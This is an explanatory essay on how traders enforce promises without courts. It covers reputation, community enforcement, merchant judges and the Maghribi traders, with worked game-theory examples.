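# How traders keep promises without courts: private ordering and community enforcement

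## Promises between traders when no court will enforce them

In private ordering, the parties to a deal, or a group they belong to, make and enforce their own rules and judge disputes under them, without relying on the state's courts. Traders have used it in many places and periods, and scholars disagree about how far it can replace courts.

In the eleventh century, a merchant in Fustat, now Old Cairo, could save a good deal of money by sending goods to Palermo in Sicily and having an overseas agent sell them there. An overseas agent buys or sells goods abroad for a merchant, who is called his principal. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) point out in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* that the agent could underreport the sale price and keep the difference. If the goods sold for 100 dinars, for example, he could write back that they sold for 80. The merchant would have trouble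 telling that this was a lie, because he was not there, letters traveled slowly, and prices in Palermo did sometimes fall.

A merchant who expects such a letter keeps his goods at home. Both men then lose, even if the overseas agent would have been honest, because the merchant can't check the agent's promise. This is the commitment problem: a trade that would benefit both sides fails because nobody can trust the one who performs last. The economist Avinash Dixit traces the problem to Thomas Hobbes. In *Governance Institutions and Economic Activity* (2009), Dixit quotes a passage from *Leviathan* (1651) saying that whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will performe after". Hobbes's solution is a common power strong enough to compel performance. The problem disappears only when goods and money are exchanged at the same time and the buyer can see what he is getting. In *Lawlessness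 and Economics* (2004), Dixit judges such trades to be a small part of economic life.

Hobbes's solution is law. If a court would make the overseas agent hand over the 20 dinars and pay a penalty on top, lying would no longer be worth it. Without a court, the merchant can still refuse to use the agent again. This is bilateral reputation, where only the cheated party stops dealing with the cheat. It works when the business the agent stands to lose is worth more to him than 20 dinars, so the two need to have many deals ahead of them, which they often don't. Under multilateral reputation, others who hear of the cheating also stop dealing with the cheat. The agent might then lose every customer he has in Fustat, and that threat can deter him even if he and this merchant would never have done business again.

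Multilateral reputation is the stronger threat, but it requires more information. Edwards and Ogilvie note that bilateral reputation requires only the two parties to learn of the cheating. For multilateral reputation to work, the news has to reach the whole group quickly and accurately, and every member needs his own reason to refuse to deal with someone who never harmed him. Whichever remedy the merchant relies on, somebody has to find out what the goods actually sold for.

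When people punish a cheat who did not harm them, scholars call it community enforcement. Private ordering is a broader term that also covers a merchant who quietly drops a dishonest overseas agent, even if nobody else punishes the agent. Some writers use it more broadly still. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) applies it to divorcing couples who write their own settlement, which a court will then enforce.

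### What "without courts" can mean

The phrase covers at least three situations, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Sometimes no court has power over the party who made the promise. Governments once had absolute immunity from suit in national courts, but they still borrowed money. In *Commerce Without Law*, the law professors Gulati and Weidemaier describe showing their students loan contracts from that era. The students often ask why lawyers bothered to write such long documents when no judge would ever read them.

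In other cases a court exists but refuses to enforce this kind of contract. Dixit gives the plainest example, a trade in something the law forbids. Courts can also refuse lawful business as a matter of policy. The legal scholar Tehila Sagy, in *What's So Private about Private Ordering?* (2011), collects instances where a state deliberately shut certain claims out of its courts, in some industries to prop up the authority of the people who already ran them.

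Even a court that is willing to hear a case may be of little use because it is slow or costly or can't establish the facts. Dixit repeats an estimate from 2000 that Indian courts had 25 million cases pending and would need 324 years to clear them, even if nobody filed another. He adds that commercial courts in post-Soviet Russia came to decide cases reasonably well, but getting their verdicts carried out remained a serious problem for smaller firms. People in rich countries make milder versions of the same complaint. Richman (2012), in *Norms and Law*, lists being "expensive, slow, and inaccurate" among the most salient features of modern courts. The merchant in Fustat would have had the most trouble with the facts, since his judge would have had to establish what a bale of goods had been worth in another country some time earlier.

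Traders depend on reputation much more in some of these situations than in others. A lender to a government that is immune from suit cannot threaten legal action at all, while a merchant facing a slow court can still make a weak threat. Seeing traders keep their word and never sue does not show whether they have a weak legal threat or none.

### Macaulay's manufacturers

Even in a rich country with a working legal system, traders often make little use of the courts open to them. The standard evidence is Stewart Macaulay's *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963). Macaulay, who taught law at the University of Wisconsin, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, an unusual method for a law professor at the time. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin.

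Under contract law, a buyer who cancels an order for 1,000 widgets must pay the seller's expenses so far plus the seller's lost profit. All ten purchasing agents (employees who buy for a firm) whom Macaulay asked about this expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 of the sales staff he asked said they often had to put up with such cancellations. "You can't ask a man to eat paper," explained one, whose firm made paper. Many clients of one industrial lawyer did not think of cancelling as a breach.

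When disputes arose, people telephoned each other and rarely went to court. Only five of 12 purchasing agents and two of ten sales managers had been in a contract dispute where both sides had lawyers, and none of the agents or managers had been through a trial. A firm of more than 40 lawyers with a large commercial practice tried about six contract cases a year. In 1961, private contracts accounted for only about one in twenty civil actions (2,779 of the 58,293 filed in federal district courts and 3,447 of the 61,138 in the main trial courts of New York State).

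Some of the deals were probably not enforceable in court. A maker of printed packaging, which can't resell a box with a customer's design on it, checked a sample of its orders from 1953 and found that three quarters had produced no agreement on terms or no contract at all. In 1956 the share was still 59.5 percent. Seven of the people Macaulay interviewed said their firms regularly used "requirements contracts", in which a supplier agrees to provide whatever quantity the buyer needs, although Wisconsin law probably did not enforce them. None of the seven thought the missing legal sanction mattered, and three of them were company lawyers who knew the law.

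The pressures that kept these firms honest look similar to the remedies open to the merchant in Fustat. One was bilateral reputation, since sellers wanted repeat orders and unhappy customers don't place them. Some buyers formalized this by sending their suppliers report cards, which included D's and F's. News of bad suppliers also spread through credit-rating services, trade association meetings and country clubs, so a supplier could lose customers it had never let down. Suing meant paying fees and taking up senior people's time, and it usually ended the relationship.

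The lawsuits that did happen fit this explanation. In Macaulay's account, perhaps the most common business contract case to reach the appeal courts was a car dealer suing a manufacturer that had cancelled his franchise. The dealer still had a lease and tools that fitted only one make of car, but no new cars to sell. He had no future business with the manufacturer to protect, so he had little reason not to sue.

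Macaulay called his study preliminary and warned that sampling error might be considerable, because 17 of the companies made machinery and none made food, textiles or petroleum products. Businesses also wrote detailed contracts for some deals. More than 100 attorneys, for example, produced a 400-page document for the $65 million sale of the Empire State Building. Habits may also have changed since the study, or may vary by industry. In a small set of interviews about half a century later, Bozovic and Hadfield again found firms relying on informal enforcement, but these firms wrote customised contracts, consulted them when problems arose, and paid for legal advice on their terms. Macaulay's narrower finding, that businesses mostly settle disputes out of court even when a working court is nearby, looks the most reliable.

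### The shadow of the law

The court may still have had an effect. People who settle privately may have a clear idea of what a judge would have given them, and Mnookin and Kornhauser called this bargaining in the shadow of the law. They studied divorce, where couples probably contested fewer than one case in ten in court. In their example, the law gives every mother custody and every father two weekends a month. A couple might agree on something quite different, such as the father paying for more time, but neither parent would accept a deal worse than the one a trial would bring. The legal rule therefore gives each of them "bargaining chips" before they start to talk.

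The same logic applies to the missing 20 dinars. Suppose the merchant has an even chance of proving his case, and a suit would cost each side 6 dinars. On average, going to court is worth 4 dinars to the merchant (half of 20, less 6) and costs the overseas agent 16 (half of 20, plus 6). If neither man minds risk, both prefer any private payment between 4 and 16 to a trial. They might settle at 9 without going to court, but the expected result of a trial still sets the range. If a suit cost each side 12 dinars instead, the merchant would lose money on average by suing. The agent knows this, so the threat of a suit would no longer give him a reason to settle, and the merchant could end up no better off than if the court refused his claim outright.

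So a shortage of lawsuits has two possible explanations. Traders may keep their promises to protect their reputations, with the law irrelevant, or they may keep them in large part because a court could enforce them, even if nobody sues. Richman complains that scholars have long confused the two. He distinguishes "order without law", where shunning or scorn replaces the state's coercion, from arrangements that rely on that coercion. Ordinary arbitration, in which a private judge or panel makes a binding decision on a dispute, relies on it. Dixit explains that if the loser refuses to pay, the court is ready to enforce the arbitrator's judgment without rehearing the case.

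Macaulay's manufacturers have been used to support both accounts. The economist Oliver Williamson, in a passage quoted by Klein (2013) in *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay*, took them as evidence that private ordering settles more disputes than courts do, contrary to what economists and lawyers had presumed. Richman places them in the law's shadow. Macaulay lends this reading some support when he remarks that a man negotiates differently when he is demanding an acknowledged right than when he is begging for a favour, even if nobody mentions the law. But the requirements contracts favour Williamson, because the buyer probably had no legal right to assert and nobody who used the contracts cared. The interviews can't settle how much of the manufacturers' honesty came from the law and how much from private ordering. Even for divorce, the subject Mnookin and Kornhauser studied,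 *The Elusive Shadow of the Law* describes the extent of the law's influence on negotiations as an open question.

### Three views of how far reputation can go

One view is that group reputation can replace courts. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argues that the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, solved the commitment problem with what he calls a coalition. Its members hired each other and refused to hire anyone known to have cheated a member. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson made a related argument about ranchers in Shasta County, California, who kept order among themselves through gossip and scorn.

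Other scholars think that reputation works only when an organisation backs it, and that informal talk among traders is not enough. They point to trades such as diamonds and cotton, many of them studied by the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, where an association sets standard contracts, appoints respected merchants as arbitrators and expels members who ignore a ruling.

The sceptics argue that both of those accounts understate how much merchants depended on courts and on collateral (property a creditor may keep if the debtor fails to pay). Edwards and Ogilvie studied the same documents as Greif and found that Maghribi traders formed legal partnerships and took disputes to Jewish and Muslim judges.

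Scholars disagree partly about what the records show. Almost everything historians know about the Maghribi traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room attached to a synagogue in Fustat where people deposited discarded writings. These papers are hard to use as evidence of how traders enforced promises, because a successful threat leaves little trace, whether it was to sue a cheat or to tell everyone about him.

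The accuracy of reputation matters just as much. An agent who writes that prices in Palermo have fallen may be telling the truth, and a group that punishes every disappointing letter will ruin honest men. Macaulay describes how a firm can be punished unfairly without anyone noticing. One firm decides that another has defaulted and refuses ever to deal with it again, and the accused firm, which may have done nothing wrong, lets the matter drop. An organisation with arbitrators can at least hear the other side. Greif and Ellickson disagree with the scholars who insist on an association, in large part over whether gossip can do as well.

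Scholars differ on how much the size of the group matters. In Sagy's survey of the literature, some treat small size as important, others, including Ellickson, disregard it, and some expect better technology to carry gossip through larger groups. In Dixit's model, social networks reach a limit, and a growing economy then has to move to formal law. Closed groups can also be captured by insiders and hostile to outsiders, as Gulati and Weidemaier mention in writing about diamonds. Courts are expensive, but they will enforce a contract between strangers.

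## How the threat of losing future partners makes honesty pay

An overseas agent tempted to cheat must weigh money he can take now against business he may lose later. Suppose he earns 10 dinars a season from honest work for all his principals together, and could make a one-time extra 60 dinars by keeping the proceeds of a large shipment. His choice depends on how much he values future income today, which economists express with a discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9, a dinar next season is worth 0.9 dinars now, and a dinar the season after that is worth 0.81. People value future income less partly because they are impatient and partly because they may never receive it. Dixit (2007), in *Economic Governance 2*, combines both reasons into a single number, so an agent who is likely to die soon is treated as impatient.

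If every merchant refuses to hire the agent after he cheats, he loses 10 dinars in each later season. In today's terms that is 9 dinars, then 8.1, then 7.29, and the whole series adds up to 90. This is more than 60, so he stays honest. In general, honesty pays when

one-time gain from cheating ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × earnings lost per season.

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the multiplier is 9. The condition for honesty is quite sensitive to patience. If δ is 0.85, the lost earnings are worth only about 57 dinars, so the agent takes the 60. Wolitzky (2022) gives a more general form of the same condition in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the game theory on this subject.

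Under bilateral reputation, only the cheated merchant stops dealing with the agent. If that merchant provides a fifth of the agent's business, the agent loses 2 dinars a season, worth 18 today. He gains 60 by cheating, so he cheats. All his future trade is worth 90 today, so to deter him, merchants who provide at least two thirds of it have to turn him away.

News also has to arrive in time. Suppose everyone will eventually refuse the agent, but he keeps earning his usual 10 dinars for three more seasons before they hear. The delay reduces his loss to 90 × 0.9³, or about 65.6 dinars, which is still enough to keep him honest. With a delay of four seasons it falls to about 59.0 and he cheats. Both figures assume, generously, that he deals honestly with everyone else while the news is on its way. If he could take another 60 dinars from a different principal next season, even a delay of one season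 would be too long, because the two frauds would be worth 114 dinars today and the trade he lost afterwards only 81.

This calculation does not depend on the number of merchants. Wolitzky points out that if everybody sees everything, there is no obvious reason why honesty should be harder to sustain in a large group than in a small one. But that assumption becomes less believable as the group grows.

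### Why merchants who lost nothing would refuse the cheat

The figure of 90 dinars depends on merchants the agent has always treated well refusing to hire him. They provide four fifths of his business, and he may be very good at selling their goods. They would lose something by refusing him, and each could leave the punishing to the others.

The group can get round this by punishing those who fail to punish. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) describe such a rule in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*. The next trader to meet a cheat cheats him back, and the cheat accepts this and returns to good standing. A trader who lets the cheat off becomes an offender himself, and his next partner cheats him. They prove that if traders are patient enough, nobody gains by departing from the rule, even if no two traders meet often.

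Traders need a lot of information to follow such a rule. When a man has just cheated somebody, his next partner has to know what the victim did before to tell whether the cheating was an offence or a deserved punishment. The rule also works partly because the punisher in this game profits by cheating someone who will not cheat back, while a merchant who turns away a capable agent has no such reward.

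Greif found an answer in which nobody has to punish the merchants who are too lenient. In his 1993 model, merchants hire overseas agents season by season, and there are more agents than merchants, so some agents are always out of work. Each merchant pays the lowest wage that will keep his agent honest. That wage, w, depends on what the agent could take by cheating, on his discount factor and on three probabilities:

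- s, the chance of forced separation, meaning that merchant and agent have to part at the end of a season for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct;
- h, the chance that an honest agent who is out of work finds a new principal in a given season;
- c, the chance that a known cheat does.

A slightly simplified version, in which agents earn nothing while out of work, shows how these fit together. Let V be the value to an honest agent of having a job, counting all future seasons, and U the value of being out of work with a good name. Then

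V = w + δ(1 − s)V + δsU

U = hV + (1 − h)δU.

The first line adds this season's wage to what the agent can expect next season, when he will either still have the job or be looking for another. The second line describes an agent looking for work, who finds it with probability h or waits a season and tries again. An agent who cheats takes 70 dinars (the usual 10 plus the extra 60) and then looks for work as a known cheat. If no merchant will hire a known cheat, c is zero and he earns nothing more as an agent. He therefore stays honest as long as V is at least 70.

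Suppose the chance of forced separation is one in ten each season and an honest man out of work has an even chance of finding a new principal. With δ at 0.9, the lowest wage that keeps him honest is about 7.6 dinars. A known cheat also wants to keep his job, but if he loses it through bad luck, the other merchants will still refuse to hire him. Honesty therefore earns him less, and it takes a wage of 13.3 dinars to keep him honest. At the going wage of 10, a merchant can trust only the honest man. He refuses the cheat to save money, regardless of how he feels about the victim.

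Refusing to hire a known cheat is in a merchant's interest only because he expects the other merchants to refuse too. If merchants hired known cheats as readily as honest agents, c would equal h. An agent who cheated would then face little more than a spell of looking for work, and the wage needed to keep an agent honest would rise to about 42 dinars. That wage would be the same for cheats and honest agents, so no merchant would have a reason to prefer an honest one. Either expectation, that others will hire cheats or that they will refuse, is therefore self-fulfilling, and the wages and probabilities don't determine which one a group will have.

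The model also needs some jobs to end for reasons other than cheating. Otherwise, a known cheat who found a job would have exactly as much to lose as anyone else, and both men would stay honest for 7 dinars. Greif assumes in the basic model that every merchant knows for certain, at no cost, who has cheated. Whether the Maghribi traders came close to this is disputed, and Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, defends his reading of the evidence against Edwards and Ogilvie.

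### When traders know nothing about each other's past

The opposite extreme from Greif's merchants is a market in which strangers meet at random, deal once and part, and each knows only what has happened to him. Economists usually treat each meeting as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both earn more if both are honest than if both cheat. A cheat's next partner doesn't know about his past cheating, so it seems to carry no penalty.

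Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that honesty can survive even here. Each trader is honest until somebody cheats him, and from then on he cheats everybody. A single act of cheating then spreads through the population, as the victim cheats his next partner, who cheats the one after. The number of cheats can at most double in each round, so in a market of 1,000 traders it takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone. A trader who cares enough about the distant future won't start cheating, because he would eventually have no honest partners left.

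To stay honest, an agent must value future income a good deal more when cheating spreads from trader to trader than when everyone hears of a fraud at once. Suppose he makes 70 dinars by cheating an honest partner and nothing when both sides cheat, and his discount factor is 0.9. In a market of four traders, he makes 70 dinars by cheating in the first round. In the second, he has a two-in-three chance of meeting a partner who is still honest, and that chance is worth 42 dinars today. The two rounds are worth 112 dinars together, while a lifetime of honest trade, including the current round, is worth 100, so he cheats. He would need a discount factor of about 0.93 to stay honest, compared with about 0.86 when everyone hears of the fraud at once.

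Adding traders weakens the threat only slowly. Because the infection roughly doubles each round at first, going from a thousand traders to a million adds only about ten rounds to its spread. Wolitzky describes the patience required as quite modest for this reason, though for any fixed discount factor, cheating pays in a large enough market.

Victims may also be unwilling to play their part. A trader who has just been cheated may prefer to stay honest for a while, since cheating others would speed up the collapse of a market he profits from. Kandori showed that for some payoffs he would cheat anyway. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, changed the rule so that outbreaks of cheating end. In one version, all the traders see the same random event, such as a public coin toss, and on one outcome they all return to honesty. This softens the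 punishment to the point where a trader is just indifferent between starting an outbreak and staying honest. Once an outbreak is under way, he has less to preserve by staying honest, so he is willing to spread it.

The change also limits the damage from mistakes. Under the original rule, one trader who accidentally delivers bad cloth can ruin the market permanently. Milgrom and colleagues report that Kandori himself thought such a system "brittle", liable to break down after even minor disturbances. Ellison replied that it need not be extraordinarily fragile, because under his rule, if mistakes are rare, outbreaks are rare and temporary.

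Both can be right, because the outcome depends on how many mistakes the whole population makes. If 1,000 traders each make one mistake in every 1,000 deals, a new outbreak starts about once a round. Wolitzky notes that Ellison's result holds when mistakes become very rare in a population of fixed size, but not if the population grows while each trader's error rate stays the same.

A few traders who always cheat do even more damage than accidents. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya studied a market in which each trader has a small, independent chance of being such a cheat. If the market is large enough, almost everyone cheats, however patient they are, because one more cheat among many hardly changes what the others experience. A rational trader who imitates the habitual cheats therefore provokes no additional reaction.

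Being able to recognise each other does little to keep traders honest if any two of them rarely meet. A trader who sees one partner's conduct per round needs a very long time to learn about thousands of people, so punishment comes too late to deter cheating. Gossip helps more. If partners can tell each other what they think of everyone else before they deal, each meeting spreads news about the whole population, and traders can identify cheats they have never dealt with. Wolitzky reports that honesty can then return under fairly mild conditions.

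### When a record shows failure but not fault

Even a complete record of a trader's past deals may not be enough to keep traders honest if it doesn't show who was to blame for the failures. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, study a very large population in which each trader sees his partner's whole history of successes and failures. A deal always fails if either side cheats, and it sometimes fails even when both are honest. A failure on a trader's record can therefore mean that he cheated, that his partner did, or that both were unlucky.

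Their best rule is a tolerant version of Kandori's. After a failure, a random draw decides whether a trader keeps his good standing or loses it permanently. Someone in bad standing always cheats and gets cheated. Tolerance keeps bad luck from ruining everyone at once, but an honest trader who meets someone in bad standing still gets a failure on his own record, which may cost him his standing too. In a fixed partnership, a failure can spoil only that relationship.

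The losses depend heavily on how tempting it is to cheat. Suppose one honest deal in ten fails by bad luck, and traders expect to stay in the market for a long time. If cheating brings an extra gain equal to a tenth of the profit on an honest deal, Fudenberg and Wolitzky's formula implies that the community can keep about 98 percent of what it would earn if everyone were always honest. If the extra gain is four tenths of the profit, the community can keep about 83 percent. At some point above 52 percent of the profit, no honest trade survives. If the extra gain exceeds the whole profit, any risk of bad luck, however small, rules out honest trade. Our agent's extra gain is six times his honest profit, so this kind of community could never keep him honest.

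Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that community enforcement works better than fixed partnerships in low-stakes dealings, but worse when the temptation to cheat or the noise is large. They assume that two partners never settle on an outcome when another stable one would leave both better off. The result also depends on no one being able to find out which side cheated.

### A private judge who records unpaid judgments

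Kandori's article also shows that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial arrangement if each person carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community revises the labels systematically. But somebody has to keep the labels up to date, and people have to bother to read them.

Milgrom and colleagues built their main model around a judge like those at the Champagne fairs, where merchants from much of Europe traded in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A merchant could sell poor goods there and leave before the buyer noticed. A judge might rule against him, but no one at the fair could seize his property once he was home. The ruling therefore seems useless unless other merchants would boycott him, and if they would do that anyway, the judge seems unnecessary.

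They made the setting as unfavourable as they could. No two traders ever meet twice, traders know nothing about their partners' past, and no trader's conduct can affect the people he will meet later, so even contagion is impossible. Without an institution, everyone cheats at every opportunity. They then added a judge, and each deal went through six steps:

1. Query. Before trading, each partner may pay the judge to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
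2. Trade. Each partner chooses whether to be honest or to cheat.
3. Complaint. Either may complain to the judge, at his own expense, but only if he made a query in step 1.
4. Judgment. If the person complaining was honest and his partner cheated, the judge awards him damages.
5. Payment. The cheat pays or refuses, and nobody can force him.
6. Record. The judge enters any unpaid judgment in a permanent record, where later partners will find it.

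Traders refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment or who has skipped the query. (In the model both sides "cheat" in such a meeting, which amounts to no trade.)

One of the article's numerical examples has the same proportions as our agent's case. Cheating brings in seven times as much as honest trade, and the discount factor is 0.9. In dinars, a query costs 3⅓ each season and a complaint costs 30. Half the value of anything a cheat hands over is lost in the transfer, perhaps because he has to sell land to pay.

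A trader in good standing earns 10 dinars a season and spends 3⅓ on the query, which leaves 6⅔. All his future seasons are worth nine times that, or 60. He loses all of that if he refuses to pay a judgment, so he will pay any judgment that costs him up to 60. To deter him from cheating, the judgment has to cost him at least the 60 he would gain. The victim has to receive at least 30, or he won't spend the 30 that a complaint costs. Only a judgment that costs the cheat exactly 60 meets all these requirements, since 30 dinars reach the victim. If the query cost 4 dinars, future trade would be worth only 54, the cheat would refuse any judgment large enough to deter him, and the system would collapse.

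A trader has little obvious reason to query his partner's record, since doing so helps deter cheating against everybody else and no future partner would learn that he had skipped it. Milgrom and colleagues deal with this by denying the right to complain to any trader who doesn't query. His partner, knowing this, will cheat him. The trader therefore pays the 3⅓ dinars to protect himself, and his query also helps make the group's boycott possible.

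If everything works, nobody cheats, so nobody complains or pays damages. The costs of complaining and paying damages matter only because they must be low enough for the threat to be believable. Traders pay only for the query, which in this example takes a third of their honest profits every season.

Traders need to know only whether a partner has an outstanding judgment against him. They never learn his full history, so a trader who cheated and then paid the judgment looks the same as one who never cheated. But Milgrom and colleagues assume that the judge always establishes the truth, which Fudenberg and Wolitzky's traders could not do.

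Unlike merchants in the model, those at the fairs had no duty to make a query before each contract. The fairs instead controlled who could enter. Milgrom and colleagues argue that this served the same purpose, because anyone inside could be presumed to have settled past judgments. They acknowledge one weakness in their account, which is that they cannot explain how news of a cheat got from one trading centre to another. Almendares (2025) mentions in a review, *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, that some researchers doubt the medieval "law merchant", the merchants' code in the title of Milgrom and colleagues' paper, existed as a legal code.

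### Paying the judge enough to keep him honest

A judge whose word can end a trader's career could demand a bribe from an honest trader by threatening to report a false unpaid judgment against him. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders may be able to resist this even if they can't warn each other. If everyone expects that a trader who pays once will face the same demand every season, the trader does better to refuse and sit out the season. The judge then gets no bribe and loses his usual fee.

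This safeguard requires slightly more patience than the basic system, and our agent is not quite patient enough. If he refuses the bribe, he earns nothing this season but keeps future trade worth 60 dinars. If he pays, he knows his honest career is over, so he cheats that day's partner and leaves with 66⅔ dinars minus the bribe. He will therefore pay any bribe below 6⅔ dinars. With a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.9, he would refuse.

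Milgrom and colleagues thought another kind of corruption would be harder to prevent, and they left the problem open. A trader with an unpaid judgment could pay the judge to hide it, cheat his next partner, and share the proceeds with the judge.

Dixit models a record-keeper who works for profit. This informant sells traders information about their partners' past, but he can also take a bribe from a partner to let the client be cheated. His fee must be low enough that clients keep enough of their honest profits to have a reason to stay honest, and high enough that he would rather keep the client than take the bribe.

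No fee works for our agent if two traders who cheat each other earn next to nothing. By Dixit's conditions, the informant then needs at least 6⅔ dinars a season to stay loyal, while the agent stays honest only if he pays at most 3⅓. With a discount factor of 0.93, a fee between about 4.5 and 5.5 dinars would work. Our agent is easily patient enough to be honest when information is free, but not when he must also pay an informant enough to stay honest.

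Milgrom and colleagues also use the price of information to explain the later spread of state courts. A state that can seize a cheat's property doesn't need a boycott, so traders can stop paying to look up every partner. On this account, state courts made an existing kind of enforcement cheaper, and the saving grew with the volume of trade. The explanation depends on state judges and officials costing about as much to run as private ones, and the article adds in a footnote that they may be corrupt too.

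## The view that group reputation can replace courts: the Maghribi traders

Greif argues that the Maghribi traders of the eleventh century came close to his hiring model, in which no merchant employs a known cheat. They were Jews from the Muslim West (al-Maghreb), which included North Africa west of Egypt and Muslim Sicily and Spain. Their families had moved from Iraq to Tunisia, and some later settled in Egypt and other centres of trade. They traded from Spain to Constantinople.

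The Maghribi traders had good reasons to use overseas agents. A ship bound for Sicily might end its voyage in Libya, and one Muslim trader lost his whole fortune in a single wreck. Merchants guarded against these risks by splitting their goods between ships and ports, so they needed agents in ports they could not visit themselves. Greif's *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) mentions a Sicilian who had at least five partnerships at the same time.

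### Letters from a synagogue storeroom

Jews stored writings that might contain the name of God in rooms like the Geniza. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that this one differed because it also held a mass of secular papers, including accounts, contracts, prescriptions and business letters. The letters are mostly in Arabic, written in Hebrew characters.

The historian Moshe Gil published every document he knew of that concerned known traders. Greif, who wrote his master's thesis under Gil, puts the total at 818. Most are letters between merchants and overseas agents, but 55 are accounts and 26 are court documents. S. D. Goitein, the other leading scholar of the collection, thought Maghribi traders had written at least 80 percent of the business correspondence.

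Nobody deposited papers systematically, and no trader's correspondence survives complete. A historian may have an angry letter without the reply, and cannot work out how often overseas agents cheated. Many of the letters survive because their owners joined the synagogue that kept them, so historians can learn far more about Maghribi merchants than about the other merchants around them.

### Agents who worked for nothing

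An overseas agent in this trade was usually a merchant himself. Two traders in different ports agreed to look after each other's goods without a fee, an arrangement Goitein called "formal friendship". A trader in Palermo, for example, sold goods sent by a trader in Fustat, who did the same for him. About 75 percent of the traders' agency relations took this form, according to the historian Jessica Goldberg's figures, which Greif uses. Many of the rest were partnerships, in which traders pooled capital for a venture and divided the profit in proportion to their contributions.

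Formal friends had few legal claims against each other. Jewish law treated an unpaid agent as a messenger, who was not normally liable if goods went missing or if he failed to act. Other agents could be hard to sue as well. *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* cites a case from 1095 in which an agent received 70 dinars and reported that he had lost all but 20. The merchant was certain the agent had cheated him but could not sue. Historians think a middle-class family spent two or three dinars a month, so the missing 50 would have supported one for well over a year.

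The traders knew of arrangements with better legal protection, such as paying the agent, but mostly did not use them. Greif infers from this that they relied on something other than courts. This is some of his best evidence, although Edwards and Ogilvie cite Goitein's remark that traders who served each other as friends more often than not had a formal partnership as well.

In Greif's account, the traders relied on each other's letters, in which they wrote about prices, sales and how other traders had behaved. An honest agent had reason to make himself easy to check. He might sell in front of witnesses and name them in his report, or point out that he had got a better price than others in the same port. He might even absorb a loss himself. A merchant in Fustat who read that his goods had sold in Palermo for 80 dinars could ask another correspondent there what similar goods had fetched.

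Greif's claim requires only that a merchant can find out about a man before hiring him and has a reason to ask, not that every trader hears of every fraud. This is much easier to believe of people who wrote letters than the basic model's assumption that everybody knows everything at no cost.

### The coalition's rules

In Greif's 1989 definition of the coalition, which Edwards and Ogilvie quote, members hire only each other and refuse to hire anyone who has cheated a member. If a known cheat trades as a merchant and his own agent cheats him, the other members do not count that as cheating.

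Nobody wrote these rules down or swore to them. Greif calls them an implicit contract, which traders followed because each expected the rest to.

The rule about cheating a cheat makes the punishment stronger in two ways. In the earlier example, a merchant in good standing could keep an agent honest for about 7.6 dinars a season, but a known cheat would have to pay about 18.5, because his agent could rob him and look for work the next season with a clean name. The rule also gives people a reason to take part in the punishment, since anyone who owes a cheat money can profit by keeping it.

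Greif's evidence for this rule is a Tunisian merchant's letter of about 1041. The merchant complains that after an accusation against him, "whoever owed [me money] conspired to keep it from [me]". The letter concerns one of five cases that Greif and his critics dispute almost line by line. In the published version of their critique, Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that none of his examples shows a coalition. They accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, but find that it was not exclusive and had no clear membership. Lisa Bernstein also reads the group as a network.

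Part of this dispute comes from Greif's own wording. In 1989 he defined the coalition as a group whose members hire only each other. In 2012 he denied ever describing it as exclusive. He said that hiring within the group was a result of the arrangement, and that he expected some exceptions. The later version is more plausible, since a merchant with a very profitable opportunity would surely hire an outsider now and then. It is also harder to refute, because a few cases of hiring outsiders no longer count against it.

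The traders could also act together against someone outside the group. Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily raised a tax on them. Greif's book chapter *On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories* describes how a trader in Palermo wrote to Nahray ben Nissim, a leading merchant in Fustat, asking him to "hold the hands of our friends" so that they would not send "even one dirham" to Sicily. The traders sailed to Tunisia instead, and a year later the ruler abolished the tax. Embargoes are hard to sustain because anyone who breaks one can sell at shortage prices. Greif finds no sign that a court or committee enforced this one, but the records are patchy, so this is only weak evidence that none did.

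### The comparison with Genoa

Greif also looked for side effects of the coalition. Merchants who rely on multilateral reputation should choose different agents and write different letters than merchants who rely on bilateral reputation and courts. He compared the Maghribis with Genoese merchants, who traded similar goods in the same waters with similar ships. His main source on Genoa is the register of the notary Giovanni Scriba, which contains 612 trade contracts from 1154 to 1164.

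The most striking difference is that Maghribi traders were much more likely than Genoese traders to work both as merchants and as overseas agents. Among traders who appear more than once in Greif's sources, 71 percent of the Maghribis did both, compared with 21 percent of the Genoese. The Genoese who did both accounted for just 11 percent of the value of trade.

The coalition's rules can explain this, because they turn a merchant's own business into a kind of deposit against his good behaviour. Suppose the agent who stays honest for 7.6 dinars a season also trades for himself, and clears 5 dinars a season after paying an agent of his own. If he cheats his principal, his own agent will cost him 18.5 dinars instead of 7.6, which is more than his trade brings in. He would then also lose the 5 dinars a season, which at a discount factor of 0.9 is worth 45 dinars today. Because he has this much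 more to lose, a wage of about 2.7 dinars is enough to keep him honest. Merchants are therefore the cheapest agents to hire, so they hire each other.

A Genoese merchant who cheated while working as an agent could still employ agents on the same terms, so his wealth was no security for his principal. It also gave him something to live on if he lost the job, so he needed higher pay than a poor man to stay honest. On this reasoning, rich Genoese should have hired poor ones as agents, and they did. For example, the noble merchant Ingo da Volta hired Ansaldo Baialardo in 1156. Ansaldo reinvested his earnings and by 1158 had built up 142 lire, more than three and a half times the price of a house.

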